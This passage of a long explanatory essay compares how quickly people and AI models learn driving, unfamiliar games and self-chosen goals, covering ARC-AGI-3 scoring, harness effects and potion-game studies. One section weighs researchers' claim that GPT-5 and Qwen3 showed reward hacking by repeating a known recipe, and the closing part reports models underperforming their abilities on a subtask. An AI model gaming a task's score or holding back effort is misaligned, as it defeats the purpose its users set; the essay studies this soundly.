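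The LessWrong essay offers a counterexample to the claim about programming languages, which is that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. But learning an interface is a much smaller task than learning a profession, and the low scores on *CL-bench* suggest that supplying the right documents is often not enough. To settle the question, researchers would have to teach the same new skill to people and to a pretrained model, with the same materials and feedback, and count the examples each needed.

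### Twenty hours at the wheel

Patel, for example, compares self-driving cars with a teenager who has had 20 hours of practice. In response to such comparisons, the LessWrong essay points out that the teenager is fine-tuning a brain that has already trained for nearly two decades. Before the first lesson, a 16-year-old can judge distances, predict where a pedestrian will step and read a road sign.

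The essay's mileages allow a rough check of Patel's claim that the cars have needed at least 1,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's earlier life. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million and 330 million hours.

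| Human experience counted | Waymo's road hours ÷ human hours | Tesla's road hours ÷ human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 330,000 | 17 million |
| 16 years awake, nearly 90,000 hours | about 75 | nearly 4,000 |

Tesla's total fits Patel's estimate and Waymo's falls well short of it, but neither measures how much data the systems needed. Much of this mileage came from cars that could already drive, but the table also leaves out the billions of simulated miles Waymo has used for training. The standards also differ, because a teenager with 20 hours of practice is a beginner, while a company that removes the driver needs a system it can trust on millions of journeys.

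Network size may also explain part of the difference. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. That is about one three-thousandth the number of synapses in a human brain. Smaller networks need more data, so according to the essay, this limit is probably a major reason for the huge mileages.

Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data is unfair, but he thinks the brain still has an advantage when the data is equal. He argues that no existing general-purpose learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

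The essay's author replies that such a program might be too large to run in a car. He sees about a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing program could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. Two years is about 17,500 hours, which is far less than either company's total and less than a teenager's waking life, but almost 900 times the 20 hours of practice. He also concedes that researchers still lack some of the ideas needed for a machine to learn to drive the way a person does.

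## Who learns an unfamiliar game faster?

The answer depends on whether we count actions, time or computation. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Six months earlier, no model had scored even 1 per cent. In games adapted from popular apps, leading models from 2025 scored less than a tenth as much as people and took more than ten times as long. Games suit the comparison better than driving because an experimenter can give a person and a program the same new game and record every move, although the two still bring different knowledge to it.

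### What people bring to a new game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids hostile creatures and uses a key to open a door. People finished it in under 2 minutes. The researchers then changed the pictures but kept the rules, so that a ladder or a key no longer looked like one. When they masked enough of the familiar cues, people needed more than 20 minutes.

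Most of the players' speed in the original game therefore came from what they knew before they started. Even the 20 minutes don't show how slowly a person with no prior knowledge would learn, because the masked game still had a figure the player controlled and a goal to reach, and adults know to look for both.

### Programs that model the game

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), a program that starts with some of the same assumptions: a game contains several kinds of object, some of them move by themselves, and touching one may have an effect. EMPA must learn which objects do what. If a blue square vanishes when the player's figure touches it and the score goes up, EMPA raises the probability that blue squares are worth collecting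 and lowers the probability that they are walls or enemies. It seeks out objects whose effects are still uncertain, and it plans by simulating moves under the rules that currently have a high probability.

On 90 simple video games, EMPA closely matched the learning efficiency of people and learned new games within minutes. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran it on games of the same family, where it solved 64 per cent of the levels and people solved 75 per cent. Unlike the human players, however, EMPA was given the description language in which the games are written and the simulator that runs it. The true rules were therefore always among those it considered, as they were for Ana in the original card game. The experiment shows that the right assumptions can produce human-like speed, but not how a learner might acquire them.

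EfficientZero V2, a program by Shengjie Wang, Shaohuai Liu and colleagues (2024), has to learn almost everything from play. It builds a world model, which predicts how the game responds to actions. One network condenses the screen into a list of numbers. Another uses that list and a possible action to predict the list for the next screen. Further networks predict the points gained, suggest promising actions and estimate how many more points the player can expect from a position. Training compares these predictions with recorded play and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

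EfficientZero V2 chooses a move by simulating actions in its world model. It might predict that jumping wins 1 point at once and leads to a position worth 2 more, while waiting wins nothing but leads to a position worth 5. Waiting has the higher total, so the program looks further along that branch and waits if the estimate holds up. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest waiting in similar positions. Because the program can simulate many moves from one recorded moment, it learns more from each real action than a program that learns only from the points it actually won.

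The usual test for such programs covers 26 Atari games and allows 100,000 decisions in each. Each decision lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the program plays each game for a little under two hours. After that, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. The human scores came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

This result is mixed. The program fell short on 11 games, and a score after two hours is weak evidence of how fast either player learned. A person may play well after ten minutes and improve only slightly after that, while the program may need the full two hours. Atari games also reward quick reactions, so a program can win without having learned faster. On the other hand, the tester had a lifetime's knowledge of objects and games, while the program began with random weights. Botos and colleagues counted the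 steps before a first win and found a much larger difference. EfficientZero V2 and another program that learned from scratch needed orders of magnitude more experience than people.

### The first win

Language models start with prior knowledge and learn new games far faster than these programs. Botos and colleagues compared eight language models with 32 people, who played in a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with objects shown as plain coloured squares. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, and five sizes of Qwen 3.5. They received each object's colour and position as text, along with a record of their earlier moves and reasoning. Their prompt also gave general hints about how such games work.

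The researchers compared how many steps people and models took to first win each level. The models' step counts were close to the human ones, with V4-Pro's the closest. Seven of the eight models matched people better than EMPA did, even though they were not given the language in which the games were written.

This measure leaves out levels that a player never wins, so a model that wins mostly on easy levels can look fast. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65 per cent of the levels, the most of any model, and the smallest Qwen solved only 11 per cent. The models seem to have often learned as quickly as people when they succeeded, but they succeeded less often. People also had only 60 seconds for each level, while the models could think for as long as they needed between steps.

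After winning a level once, people took a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including detours already described as unnecessary in their reasoning. The larger Qwen models did this less often, and DeepSeek's models hardly ever did.

The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which reflect brain activity. Botos and colleagues showed each model the positions a person had seen, recorded the numbers inside the network, and fitted a formula to predict the person's scans from those numbers. They tested the formula on scans not used in the fitting. In the visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best models and below 0.015 for EfficientZero V2. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation, although Botos and colleagues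 note that similar studies report values in this range.

Cutting the record of earlier moves to a tenth of its length barely changed the predictions of the brain data. These predictions seem to depend on how a model represents the current position rather than on what it has learned during the game, so the brain data are not evidence about learning speed.

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) strictly limited playing time and found a much larger human advantage. The study adapted 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam. Its 106 human participants each played ten games, with two minutes for each game. The seven models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-32B. These models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the testing program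 paused the game after every second of play. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its actions for the next second.

The best model averaged 8.5 per cent of the median human score. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 game scores together and takes the hundredth root, so very low scores pull it down sharply. They counted any score below 1 per cent as 1 per cent, and models scored that low on 30 to 40 per cent of the games. A model that scored 1 per cent on 35 games and 27 per cent on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 8.5 per cent but an ordinary average of about 18 per cent. The 8.5 per cent average therefore reflects almost complete failure on about a third of the games and weak play on most of the others.

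Slow reactions probably don't explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that need little coordination. They had the most trouble with games that rely on memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. All seven models date from 2025, so the study doesn't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

### Getting better with practice

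A player who does badly at first may still learn quickly from repeated attempts. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, using three games in which the tempting move is often a bad one. In a small version of Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few legal moves later. The other games were Four in a Row and CircleCat, where the player builds walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. A program rated every legal move, so the researchers could detect better decisions even when the player lost.

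The analysis covered 32 people, each of whom played one game at least 11 times. All 12 Four in a Row players improved at choosing the best column, all nine CircleCat players improved at lengthening the cat's escape route, and 10 of the 11 Othello players improved their decisions in critical positions.

Guo and colleagues also tested four designs of language-model agent, called CEL, EvoTest, EvolveR and ReasoningBank, which store lessons from past games. The agents' play sometimes improved but often got worse again. One CEL agent had noted that it should close off shared escape routes early, but in two consecutive games it waited until the cat was beside the edge, and both times the cat escaped through the same square.

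Neither the people nor the agents won many games. The median person won none of the first ten games of Four in a Row and one of the last ten, and won none of the first or last ten games of Othello. People's moves improved, but seldom enough to beat the computer opponent. The paper doesn't name the language model behind the agents, so we can't tell from the results whether a stronger model would have kept its gains.

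*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated play with named models, including some of the strongest of 2026. It uses 20 text games whose hidden rules are new and sometimes contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players see the available actions and get five or ten attempts, with a score at the end of each. Between 21 and 30 students played each game. Eleven models played through OpenCode, a harness (software that connects a model to its task) that lets them run programs and save files.

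In the table, 100 is a reference score for each game, usually the best possible score. Improvement is the average score on the last few attempts minus the average on the first few.

| Player | Best score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code | 81.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in OpenCode | 80.1 | 23.0 |
| Top three students in each game | 79.1 | 18.9 |
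| GPT-6 Astra, in OpenCode | 76.2 | 23.8 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, in OpenCode | 34.0 | 9.2 |

Ten of the eleven models in OpenCode scored higher than the average student and also improved more. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top students scored higher than any agent, but they picked the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game, while they averaged each model's score over three runs.

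Students could not use code, but an Opus 5 agent wrote programs to work out the hidden formula in a game called Model Auditor. The two best students in that game had almost stopped testing the formula by their fourth attempt, so their scores may reflect boredom or confidence as much as ability to learn.

The study also gives some evidence that the best students explored more. When an attempt went worse than the one before, they set a personal best on the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents. Students were also less likely to repeat a sequence of actions from one attempt to the next. One Opus 5 agent, by contrast, tried a single combination of valuable gems, failed, and concluded that it should never combine such gems again.

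The difference between 33 and 22 per cent is weak evidence about people and models in general. The figures are 13 of 39 setbacks for the top three students and 52 of 238 for the agents, all on the ten games that stayed the same between attempts. Even if every setback were independent, chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. The agents were six versions of Opus 5, one of which kept no memory between attempts and so could not learn from a setback. None of the six used OpenCode or Claude Code, in which Opus 5 scored higher.

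Changing only the harness made a large difference to some models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The choice of harness matters even more for ARC-AGI-3.

### How ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of squares in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a square. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not how to win. The first level is easy, and later ones combine rules that the player should have discovered by then.

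Nothing in the game changes until the player acts. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves that affect the game as actions, so a model can reason at length between moves without lowering its score.

Ten people tried each game. For every level, the ARC Prize Foundation ranks those who completed it by number of actions and uses the median as the human baseline, h. If a model takes a actions to complete the level, its score is

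S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that matches the baseline scores 1, or 100 per cent. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play elsewhere. The model scores zero on any level it doesn't complete.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. A model that completes only the first three levels, at the human baseline, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10 per cent. A score of 10 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model solved a tenth of the levels or took ten times as many actions as a person.

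The foundation included a game only if at least two of the ten people completed every level. Its statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some untrained people can solve each game, though a typical person might fail several of them.

### From 0.50 to 99.9 per cent

Under the current scoring rule, which uses the median of the ten people as the baseline, the highest score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation adopted this rule in April. The original baseline was the second-best of the ten people, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the highest score under that rule as 0.37 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

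*OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in Alberto's AI newsletter, gives scores of 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies.

Most of this rise seems to come from models understanding more of the games. ARC Prize found that leading models tended either to miss the rules or, once they understood them, to play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even when they solved a game. GPT-6 Astra recorded the rules and positions in its own compact notation, similar to algebra, and used it to plan sequences of moves.

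Practice on similar games may account for part of the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. It also reports that Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did well on games with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on games that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same general type, although his test can't show what Anthropic used. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra also did well in *Learn2Play Bench* on text games that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3.

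GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with another harness, the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort on the Standard harness. The article also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

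Memory also made a large difference in OpenAI's July test of Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them clearly. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

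The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer than the Standard harness for comparing models with people, because a person remembers the reason for the last move without having to write it down. ARC Prize now reports results from both, but it prefers the Standard harness for comparing models with each other because every model gets the same conditions.

Researchers still disagree about what holds models back on these games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a later paper, argues that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. Models can receive the grid as rows of numbers, while people see a picture and recognise its shapes at once. The foundation argued at launch that perception was not the obstacle. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a version of one game with a harness that researchers built using some of the public games, and zero without it. The model could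 therefore read the grid well enough to play that game with help, but it may not see objects as easily as a person does. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness.

### Actions, time and computation

The best model now uses fewer actions than the typical person on ARC-AGI-3. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human median. Counting actions comes close to measuring sample efficiency, but it favours a player that thinks for a long time before acting. People often find it easier to press a key and see what happens than to work out the result in advance, and the participants received a $5 bonus for completing a game however many actions they took.

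People have a clear advantage in time in *AI GameStore*, where models took 12 to 18 times as long to play the same two minutes. On ARC-AGI-3, people attempted about one game every ten minutes in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize doesn't give a comparable time per game for Astra, but it found that runs were about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. The time a model takes can therefore change a great deal without any change in its weights, and faster chips would shorten it further.

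Computation is harder to compare, because published figures give a model's price and not its energy use. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 on the 55-game test set, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the model was about 27 times as expensive. Most of the human payment was for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the brain runs on about 20 watts, which at household electricity prices costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. The model's price also covers chips, buildings and any profit, so dividing it by the brain's electricity cost would greatly overstate the difference in energy. Neither the model's price nor the brain's electricity cost includes the learning each player did before the game.

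## What goals do people and models choose when nobody sets one?

People often choose tasks they have not yet mastered. In the games described so far, players knew they were supposed to win, but in a potion-brewing game with six hidden recipes, players could decide what to attempt. Most people tried to learn all six recipes, while three of the five language models tested spent nearly all their turns on one potion. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, explored almost as widely as people did and learned more.

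### How people form goals

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, define a goal as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to bring about. They treat choosing a goal much like any other decision, in which a person estimates what each option is worth and sometimes tries a less familiar one. The estimate may come from experience, since people tend to return to tasks they have succeeded at, or from prediction, as when a student decides to become a doctor because they expect the salary to pay for a comfortable life. People also copy goals from one another, and sharing a T-shirt colour with a group is often enough to make someone adopt its goals.

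Curiosity draws people towards tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless. People can find such tasks by tracking their learning progress, the recent change in their performance. A basketball player whose success rate at free throws has risen from 20 to 50 per cent is making progress, but one who always scores or always misses is not. In the experiments that Molinaro and Collins review, people chose activities partly by learning progress and moved on to harder ones as they improved.

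Many human goals have no obvious use. Gareth Wild set out to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. Children asked to fetch objects from a room do it efficiently, but when asked to do it playfully they add unnecessary steps, such as following a pattern on the floor. In *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search*, Chu and Schulz suggest that setting up problems that take needless effort is a defining feature of human play. People can also invent goals on request. In *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation*, Davidson, Gureckis and Lake (2022) let people play in a virtual version of a child's bedroom and then asked them to create a game with a scoring system.

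*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that even foolish or impossible goals are valuable because they give structure to thinking. A child who decides to build a ladder to the moon has to consider how long it must be and what would hold it up. Those ideas may be useful later, even if the child never builds the ladder. The argument explains how people could benefit from such goals, but it doesn't show that people set them for that reason.

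### Six potions and no instructions about which to make

Experimenters usually set the goal themselves, so few experiments measure which goals people choose. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues designed a computer game to measure this and had 175 students at the University of California, Berkeley, play it. On each turn, the student picked one of six potions to make, then added ingredients to a cauldron. A flask filled with the potion if the ingredients and their order were right, and stayed empty otherwise.

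Four of the potions needed two ingredients from a set of four, and two needed all four. That allows 12 recipes for a short potion (4 × 3) and 24 for a long one (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Some recipes were related. One long recipe, for example, was two short ones in sequence, so a student who noticed this could save many attempts.

The game began with 12 practice turns, two for each potion. The students could then attempt any potion they liked on each of the next 144 turns. Finally, they took a surprise test in which they had to make each potion four times without seeing the results. The test also included two new potions whose recipes a student could work out from one of the long recipes. The students received course credit for taking part but no bonus for success, and nobody told them to learn all the recipes.

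Ordinary learning progress is a poor guide in this game because every attempt at a potion fails until the student finds the recipe. The researchers therefore proposed a hidden form of progress, based on the share of recipes still untried:

1 − (recipes tried ÷ recipes possible)

The value drops to zero once the student finds the recipe. If a student has tried 9 of the 12 recipes for a short potion and 6 of the 24 for a long one without success, the values are 0.25 for the short potion and 0.75 for the long one. The short potion is therefore closer to being solved, although the student's success rate is zero for both.

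A formula combining this measure with past success best explained the choices of an estimated 63 per cent of the students, compared with only 12 per cent for the same formula with ordinary learning progress. Students tended to pick potions that they still often failed to make but were close to solving. A student who kept trying one potion until it worked would show a similar pattern. The researchers therefore added a term for repeating the last choice, and the ranking of the explanations stayed the same.

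The students fell into four groups. The largest, with 75 students, succeeded on 59 per cent of their free turns and 86 per cent of the test. Another 53 struggled with the long potions but kept choosing them, and 39 switched often and learned little. The remaining eight kept making a few potions they had already mastered, and their success rate fell from 67 per cent on the free turns to 46 per cent on the test.

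### How five language models played

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, turned the game into text and ran it 50 times with each of five models. Four were general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The fifth, Centaur, is a language model trained further on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. Before each choice, the model received the rules and a list of its earlier attempts and their results.

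The last column of the table, e^H, shows how widely each player spread its choices. Here H is the average entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of turns spent on each potion. The value is 6 if a player chooses all six potions equally often and 1 if it only ever chooses one.

| Player | Success on free turns | Success on test | Repeated the last potion | Chose a short potion | Effective number of potions |
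|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 61% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 62% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 88% | 1.2 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 63% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 62% | 1.1 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people on the free turns but did much worse on the test. In its median run, GPT-5 succeeded on almost every free turn, which is possible only if it found a recipe during practice and then kept choosing that potion. Its median test score was 17 per cent, or about one in six, the score expected of a player who knows only one recipe.

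A high success rate on the free turns therefore does not show fast learning. A player with a perfect memory who tried untested recipes at random would fail about 45 times before finding all six. About 11 of those failures would fall in the practice turns, leaving 34 in the 144 free turns, a success rate of 76 per cent. GPT-5's 87 per cent is higher than such a player could normally expect, because GPT-5 avoided the failures that come with trying untested recipes.

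Gemini was close to that ideal, at 70 per cent, and had learned nearly every recipe by the end. It also resembled people in how often it switched potions and how often it chose the easier ones. So not all language models choose narrowly. But Gemini was no better than people at working out the two new potions. It succeeded 9 per cent of the time and people 15 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

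Claude did badly in a different way. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list, and in the median run it never succeeded on a free turn. No potion has more than 24 possible recipes, so it must have repeated recipes that had already failed. Overall, Claude chose short potions about as often as people did, but people mixed short and long potions, while Claude spent some runs almost entirely on a short one and others almost entirely on a long one, depending on which came first.

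Centaur spread its choices widely but learned little. Although it was trained on human data, it did not follow the students' pattern of working on one potion, solving it and moving on.

Molinaro and colleagues also found that people differed from one another more than runs of the same model did. This is true of the choice of potions, since nearly every GPT-5 run chose the same one, but success rates on the free turns varied more among Qwen3's runs than among people (a standard deviation of 38 points, against 22). The comparison is also between 175 individuals and 50 runs of a single model, so testing whether a model is unusually uniform would require one person to play 50 times with no memory of earlier games. The comparison is still fair for the study's purpose, which was to judge whether models can stand in for human participants in research.

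### Reasoning, personas and a change of wording

The researchers then tested whether changing the conditions would make the models behave more like people. In one version, they asked the model to reason step by step, in up to 100 words, before each answer. In another, they told it to respond as a university student taking part in a study for course credit. Two other versions kept the structure of the game but replaced the potions, one with acrobatic moves and the other with invented words, so that a model had to combine "blickets" to make a "dax". Each cell in the table gives the success rate on the free turns, then on the test.

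| Version | Gemini | GPT-5 | Qwen3 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70%, 99% | 87%, 22% | 68%, 19% | 7%, 16% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 79%, 100% | 99%, 32% | 85%, 38% | – |
| Student persona | 77%, 98% | 88%, 23% | 68%, 20% | – |
| Acrobatic moves | 59%, 96% | 95%, 25% | 80%, 23% | 45%, 36% |
| Invented words | 64%, 98% | 95%, 28% | 72%, 22% | 17%, 32% |

Reasoning helped Qwen3 most, doubling its test score and reducing how often it repeated its last potion from 94 to 69 per cent of the time. With reasoning, GPT-5 learned slightly more but chose even more narrowly. Gemini switched potions more often than people did, probably because it found the recipes sooner and had turns left to practise them.

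The student persona barely affected GPT-5 or Qwen3. It made Gemini less like a student in one respect, since Gemini went through all six potions in a fixed order about 10 times per game, while people did so twice. Claude did much better with acrobatic moves, so its original failure was not a general inability to play this kind of game, but it still chose one move almost every time.

A second game gave similar results. The player fills fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish, and switching to another animal empties the net. The available amounts of each animal keep changing, so giving up a half-full net is sometimes the better choice. People stick with their current animal too long. Gemini and Qwen3 did so to about the same degree, GPT-5 stuck with it longer, and Centaur switched too soon. Claude switched only once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. Gemini's similarity to people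 is weaker evidence here because the human data was public and could have been part of its training. The prompt also told models to score as many points as possible, so they were choosing a means to an assigned goal.

### Is sticking to one potion reward hacking?

Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as indicative of reward hacking, which usually means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The models did exploit a recipe that worked, but the game kept no score. The label fits only if the real purpose was to learn all six recipes, and the researchers did not tell the people or the models this. The prompt included the question "Which potion would you like to create?", and naming a potion the model knows how to make is a reasonable answer.

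People may have explored for reasons other than an interest in the recipes. Their instructions said they could try the same potion again or choose another, and that the game would become clearer as they kept trying. The models' text prompt included neither remark. Students may also have become bored with brewing the same potion, or guessed that a psychologist wanted to see them learn.

To test the effect of the instructions, Molinaro and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play on a website that reproduced the students' version, with the same instructions. It still repeated its last potion 84 per cent of the time. Different instructions therefore can't explain all of the narrowness, although having to read and click on a screen may have caused some of GPT-5.4's errors.

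The same experiment counts against reward hacking as a general explanation. GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked, and in its median run it never succeeded on a free turn. Claude failed in a similar way in the text version. Both models may have been continuing a pattern, because a long record of choosing potion 1 makes "potion 1" a likely next entry. GPT-5's repeated potion usually worked, so a preference for success and a tendency to repeat would lead to the same choices.

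How much a model reasoned could also matter. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort but mention no such limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which normally reasons before it answers, so part of the difference between the two models may come from their settings. The step-by-step version only partly tests this, because it limited reasoning to 100 words and did not carry it over to the next turn. In ARC-AGI-3, preserving a model's reasoning between moves greatly improved its results.

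The study includes none of the models that later did best on unfamiliar games, such as GPT-6 Astra. A useful next experiment would be to announce the test at the start. If GPT-5 then learned all six recipes, its narrow choices in this study would reflect how it interpreted an open-ended question. If it still stuck to one potion, that would suggest it explores poorly even when it has a reason to explore.

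### Inventing a way to pass the time

Players in the potion game choose from a menu, but Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked people and OpenAI's GPT-4o to make up their own tasks. The 176 people saw a list of objects in an imaginary room and had to invent at least three ways of using them to pass the time, each with a goal and a scoring system. The list included another person for some participants and a mannequin for the rest. GPT-4o did the same, either from the basic prompt alone or with a profile of one participant's values and style of thinking.

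When another person was in the room, 58 per cent of the tasks that people invented involved more than one player, compared with 29 per cent of GPT-4o's tasks with the basic prompt and 24 per cent with a profile. Relaxation and housework made up 32 per cent of people's tasks, but GPT-4o almost never proposed either. When it was given a profile, 74 per cent of its tasks were mental or artistic, such as writing or playing music.

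Lu and colleagues report that giving GPT-4o a description of a person's values did not make its tasks more like people's. People who valued change over tradition invented tasks that other people rated as slightly more novel and more fun, but GPT-4o did not reproduce such patterns even with the description.

Raters who did not know the source found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and somewhat more fun than people's. The comparison may favour the model, because the raters saw all 575 human tasks but only the first task GPT-4o wrote for each profile. If people ran short of ideas by their third task, that would lower their average ratings.

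Lu and colleagues attribute the difference in content partly to GPT-4o's lack of a body and of motives such as a wish for company. They also suggest that post-training contributes, because developers reward answers that people find engaging, and few people would rate "lie down for a while" highly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a comparison with a base model, which has had no such training, would help. The experiment also tested only one model, now old, and measured what GPT-4o writes when someone asks for ideas, which may differ from what an agent would do in a room.

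### What it means for a model to choose

In the weakest sense, a model chooses a goal whenever it names one of several options, and the potion game requires no more than that. After the model picks a potion, the program adds a line to the next prompt stating which one it chose. From then on, the model works towards a goal stated in its prompt, much as it would if the experimenter had picked the potion.

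A choice is better evidence of a goal if it keeps guiding the model without such a reminder. Molinaro and Collins's definition also requires the agent to be motivated to reach the goal. In their account, people experience reaching a goal as a reward, which makes them more likely to choose similar goals later. A model's weights stay fixed during the game, so a success can influence its later choices only through the written record. GPT-5's preference for a potion that had worked is consistent with such an influence, but it doesn't show that the model experiences success as a reward the way a person does.

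During post-training, developers reward models for giving people what they ask for, so a model may treat "choose whatever you like" as one more request to satisfy. Its answer may then reflect what it has learned about good answers more than any lasting preference. Claude's results changed when potions became acrobatic moves, so results from one version of a game may not be enough to show a stable preference.

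The people in these experiments were also following instructions. The students took part for course credit, and Lu and colleagues paid their participants to invent tasks. Molinaro and Collins argue that there is no sharp line between internal motives and external rewards, since someone may paint for pleasure and also want a beautiful picture. Both experiments therefore compare how people and models use the freedom that an instruction leaves them. A child alone with a box of blocks needs no instruction to begin, whereas a language model produces nothing until it receives input. Software can keep a model running without a task, and recording what it does over several days would be more like watching the child.

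## Do models use all their abilities to reach a goal they are given?

Language models often don't use all their abilities to reach a goal, according to the most direct test so far. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues found that models measured toy blocks less carefully when measuring was one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task, and most of them built worse towers than their measuring skills allowed. But the experiment didn't test people, and its models are now old. Some of the shortfall may also come from poor judgement about how much measuring is enough, which is a lack of ability rather than effort.

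### How psychologists separate effort from ability

A person who leaves a puzzle unfinished may lack the skill or may not have tried for long. Psychologists use unsolvable anagrams to take skill out of the comparison, but this is hard to do. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, only 44 of 116 people reached the unsolvable anagram, and the rest got stuck on an earlier, solvable one. The researchers timed each person on the first anagram they failed to solve. People gave up after just under six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of more than four minutes.

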